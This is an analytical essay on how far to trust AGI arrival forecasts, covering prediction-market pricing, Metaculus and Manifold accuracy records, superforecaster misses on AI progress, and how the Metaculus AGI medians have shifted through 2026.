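The error can also go the other way. The same trader would value the opposite contract at 0.40 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 25 cents. If the exchange collects a full dollar for each pair of opposite contracts, the trader will bet against AGI only when the "yes" price is above 75 cents. At any price between 37 and 75 cents, someone who thinks the probability is 60% has no reason to put in new money to correct the price.

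Exchanges can remove most of this problem by paying interest on the money tied up in positions. Shorter contracts also help. With one year to run, the trader stays out only when the price is between 57 and 62 cents.

Interest doesn't help if traders doubt that their winnings will be useful to them. AGI might make everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters, or cause so much disruption that nobody can collect. Both possibilities lower the price of "yes" contracts, which pay only if AGI arrives, and so make the market's forecast date too late. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI may push the price up somewhat by buying "yes" as insurance. These effects matter less when the event is mild enough to leave banks and exchanges working normally.

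The real-money contracts on AGI require only a company announcement, and nobody has to test the system. The crypto wallet Solflare lists contracts from the exchange Kalshi. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed prices of 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% for before 2030 and 73% for before 2031. These contracts pay if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, but an announcement of "AGI-level" AI doesn't count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which covers only an announcement by OpenAI, showed 44% for before 2030 in April 2026.

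These are forecasts of what companies will say. Both sets of prices predate OpenAI's September remark about the onset of AGI, which on a plain reading falls just short of an explicit claim to have achieved it. The June prices also look odd. They imply that if no company has announced AGI before 2029, there is a 19% chance of an announcement that year, but that the chance then drops to 7% for 2030. There is no obvious reason for such a fall, so the later contracts may have had few traders.

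Manifold's copy of the strong question uses mostly the same definition as Metaculus, although it keeps the old requirement of 75% in every exam subject. On 18 April 2026, Manifold's expected date was 2036.38, more than three years later than the September 2032 median on Metaculus a month earlier. But Manifold shows a mean and Metaculus a median, so the dates could be this far apart even if the two sites agreed completely. For example, if AGI were equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 or 2060, the median would be 2032 and the mean 2038.

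The difference between the mean and the median also confused a trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a much larger market with about 1,100 traders. The headline date, which is a mean, was 2031, yet the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. By May 2026, the headline date had moved to 2046. Traders treat 2049 as "2049 or later", so at least half the probability must be in the 2040s to produce a mean of 2046. This market requires an AI to pass a high-quality Turing test, so the late date may reflect doubts that anyone will train an AI to do that more than doubts about AI itself.

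Manifold's copy of the strong question has only 23 traders and a total volume of about 12,000 mana, the site's play money. New users get 1,000 mana free and, according to AI Impacts, can't withdraw it as cash. Manifold's expected date was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, while the Metaculus median moved from April 2030 in February to June 2033 in October. The Manifold price probably didn't change because hardly anyone was trading, so it is weak evidence of what traders believed.

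Markets on nearer milestones would avoid the long wait and the doubts about payment. LEAP panellists, for example, forecast when AI will reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. A contract on this milestone could pay out within a few years, while money still has value. But somebody would still have to estimate how much closer such a milestone brings AGI, and Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about that step.

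## What the track record shows about distant dates

Neither AGI question has resolved, so evidence on how far to trust their medians has to come from other forecasts. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.5² = 0.25, so anyone who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

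### How Metaculus has done on AI

Vasco Grilo, a forecaster whose data Alexander used in his 2023 essay, averaged Metaculus's Brier scores by how long before resolution each forecast stood:

| Time before resolution | All questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction | AI questions | Metaculus Prediction (AI) | Community Prediction (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.128 | 0.198 |
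| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.142 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.119 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.107 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0 | – | – |

The sample shrinks at longer horizons, to eight questions at five years and a single AI question at three years. The rows also cover different questions. Grilo found that longer-running questions tended to be about less likely events, which makes a low score easier to get. If 10% of events happen, someone who always forecasts 10% will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events.

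On AI questions a year ahead, the Community Prediction, the figure people cite, averaged 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus has since retired, gave more weight to users with good records and did much better, averaging 0.107. But there were only 13 questions. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so three questions on which the Metaculus Prediction was confidently right and the Community Prediction confidently wrong would more than account for the gap.

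In March 2023 a critic argued that Metaculus's performance on yes-or-no AI questions was "near chance", based on a Community Prediction score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only a small subset of its AI questions, and that the score for all 64 was 0.207. It added that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. When its staff simulated the 64 questions assuming the Community Prediction was calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

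Metaculus was right that 0.207 is better than chance and doesn't show poor calibration. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell the reader very little, for example by saying 50% about events that are even bets. The 0.207 is also an average over the whole time each question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer was often becoming clear. Grilo's one-year figure is more useful to someone planning ahead.

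Metaculus did better on questions with a numerical or date answer, which matter more here because the AGI questions are of this kind. It scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most *x*, and *o* is the actual answer, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*o* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is at most *x* and 0 otherwise, and the question's range runs from 0 to 1. This amounts to asking "will it happen by this date?" for every date in the range and averaging the Brier scores. On 88 AI questions the Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103, so its advantage disappeared on these questions. One of the study's authors added that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI questions where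 it did worst, and that pushing it further in the same direction made this worse. The retired aggregate would therefore not necessarily have given a better date for AGI.

An even spread is very easy to beat on a question with a range as long as the AGI ones. Suppose the range runs from 2020 to 2200 on a linear scale and AGI arrives in 2035. Lower scores are better, and an even spread would score about 0.257. A forecaster certain of 2060 would score 25 ÷ 180, or 0.139, despite being wrong by 25 years.

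Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied forecasts that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The Metaculus Prediction beat an even spread on about 70% of them, but its average score was well below the site's average for questions of this type, even though the tournament offered prize money. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and may have slightly overestimated the economic indicators. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so the forecasts as a whole showed no sign of bias.

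Accuracy did not fall as the gap between a question's closing date and its resolution grew to about two years. That is mildly reassuring, but the AGI medians people cite have usually been five to ten years away. Prieto also doubted that some of the indicators had much to do with AI. For example, many of the supercomputers in the computing-power questions mostly ran numerical simulations.

These studies are dated, since nearly all of their forecasts were made before ChatGPT became widely used. Metaculus has published a lot since then, but mostly about forecasting bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) brings together 11 Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026. It compares bots with professional forecasters and has no separate accuracy score for questions about AI.

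Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) is a long-running AI question that resolved more recently. It opened in March 2023, and 1,229 people forecast on it. The last median before the announcement on 7 August 2025 was only a week late, but Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole period. The Community Prediction scored 59.2 relative to other users, far better than the average forecaster. However, it earned only 7.0 points over those two years and five months, a little better than the zero points earned by spreading probability evenly across the possible dates.

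### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers from the XPT, the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave later AGI dates than experts. Four were AI benchmark questions, three about test scores and one about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

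The four results aren't independent, because a general speed-up in AI would raise every score at once. Based on the superforecasters' probabilities, the chance of getting all four would be about 3 in 100,000 if they were independent, but it could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. That is still a bad miss, but it is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

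A habit of expecting little change doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the same superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. They expected 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have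 solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd included his own mistakes, such as expecting AI to reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected even less, but AI reached 94% by September. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

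According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), better forecasters have not fixed the problem. It reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Alexander adds that some experts don't think anything is wrong. Their view is reasonable, because 5% events should happen one time in twenty, and people remember the surprises better than the many breakthroughs that failed to arrive on time. But the pattern has now appeared across several benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, so bad luck on a few questions is a poor explanation.

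The pattern is not universal. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, but 7 points too high on a software one. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

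In Epoch AI's sample, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so these results give no reason to trust early AGI dates more. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation in the XPT between short-range accuracy and views about long-term risks. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do real jobs.

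The superforecasters' mistakes also don't justify simply moving the Metaculus date earlier, because Metaculus users already give much earlier dates than superforecasters do. Todd thought many of his early forecasts were too slow because he had only half believed that a faster trend, which began in 2024, would last. Forecasters who have since accepted that trend have already made the correction. Forecasts on the weak question may even have been too early. Their median was once January 2026, according to a summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, and the question was still open that October, though a later ruling could backdate the answer.

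### What happens beyond ten years

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, wrote in his 2015 book *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from obvious ones and lucky hits (quoted in *Hurdles of using forecasting*). In his earlier research, expert accuracy had fallen toward chance by five years out. Tetlock also published a more encouraging study in 2023, in which experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on 25-year forecasts of slow-moving features of world politics.

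The two findings are compatible. Someone who answered 7.6% to every question would score 0.07 if 7.6% of the events happened, so a low score may mostly reflect how rare change was. Experts can be good at judging that most things will stay the same for 25 years but bad at predicting when the exceptions will happen, which is the skill AGI forecasting requires.

Some of what drives AI, such as spending on computing power, has followed fairly steady trends, which forecasters may be able to extend further into the future than political trends. In the XPT, a simple rule that continued the current trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters. But applying such a rule to AGI would require a measure of AI progress with an agreed value at which AGI arrives, and nobody has one.

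*Hurdles of using forecasting* also explains why a good short-range record can hide poor long-range forecasting. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. In every year without a pandemic, a forecaster who always says 0% will score better than one who always says 2%. Even after 50 years with one pandemic, their average Brier scores would be 0.0200 and 0.0196, so close that they barely distinguish the forecaster who understood the risk from the one who ignored it.

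### How the AGI dates have moved

Since the AGI questions can't yet be scored, the next best test is to see how their medians have changed. The early figures come from the Lifeboat Foundation's summary and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and most of the later ones from Metaculus's own pages and Longterm Wiki's copies:

| When | Weak question | Strong question |
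|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open |
| First half of 2022 | 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| About early 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
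| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Forecasts should respond to news, so large changes are not a fault in themselves, but forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but knows they will say 60% next month, they already have a reason to say 60% today. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. A 40% forecast could be equally likely to rise to 60% or fall to 20%, but not equally likely to rise to 60% or stay at 40%.

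This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, and medians don't follow it exactly. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves back a year for every year that AGI doesn't arrive. The forecast is still sound, because the chance of an early arrival balances the delay. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bias, while one that keeps moving earlier, as both medians did from 2020 to early 2023, needs more explanation.

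The strong question's median has since made a round trip, from 4 April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 that October and back to 15 April 2030 in December 2026. Reading between the October quartiles, the chance of AGI by April 2030 fell from 50% to about 33% and then returned to 50%. A sound forecast can do this. If a forecast starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in it should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves. For a 50% forecast that is 0.25, and these two changes add up to only about 0.06. (More frequent readings would give a larger total.)

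Metaculus also seems to have changed the question's range during this period. In February 2025 it ran to December 2199, and a year later the page showed 2020 to 2079. This change is unlikely to have caused the later median. If Metaculus dropped the probability after 2079, the median would have moved earlier, and if it kept that probability as an open-ended remainder, the median would have stayed the same. Users who redrew their curves on the new scale might have shifted it somewhat, but there was also news that pointed to later dates. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called AGI before 2029 substantially less likely, because progress that year had been slower than the very fast pace its author had thought possible. The weak question's median was also ten months later in October 2025 than in December 2024. By spring 2026 opinion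 was turning again, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact.

The earlier fall led to an argument about whether it could have been predicted. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI system that could play Atari games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, and the weak question's median dropped sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, wrote that he had spent his life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" years after he had.

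*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a post by Jotto999, objected that a track record needs numerical forecasts recorded in advance, with clear conditions and enough cases to rule out luck. According to the post, Yudkowsky had no such forecasts for AI timelines and had declined to name years, partly because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. The post also argued that if he knew the Metaculus crowd was wrong, he could have entered his own forecast.

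Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato, and that Metaculus users should have updated earlier because it combined components researchers had already published. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but accepted that he couldn't prove it and thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus.

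A forecaster on the weak question explained the drop differently. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, as the criteria require, until Gato did. He then moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. The community forecast was 2042 at the time. On this account, the drop was a sensible response to news about the criteria and didn't show that the crowd had been slow to see AGI coming.

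In December 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050", which at least committed him to a direction. By October 2022 the median on the strong question had moved from the late 2050s to 2040. He deserves some credit for that, but "well before 2050" fits 2025 as well as 2040, and one large shift in opinion is only one observation. The movement has also not continued in the same way, since the median on the weak question was later in October 2026 than in early 2023.

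In a remark that Jotto999 quoted, Yudkowsky himself suggested a better test, in which Metaculus users predict what their own forecast will be in three years. The question would resolve then even if AGI had not arrived. It could use the probability of AGI by a fixed date to avoid the problem with medians. If users expected that probability to be much higher in three years, they would be admitting that their current forecast was too low.
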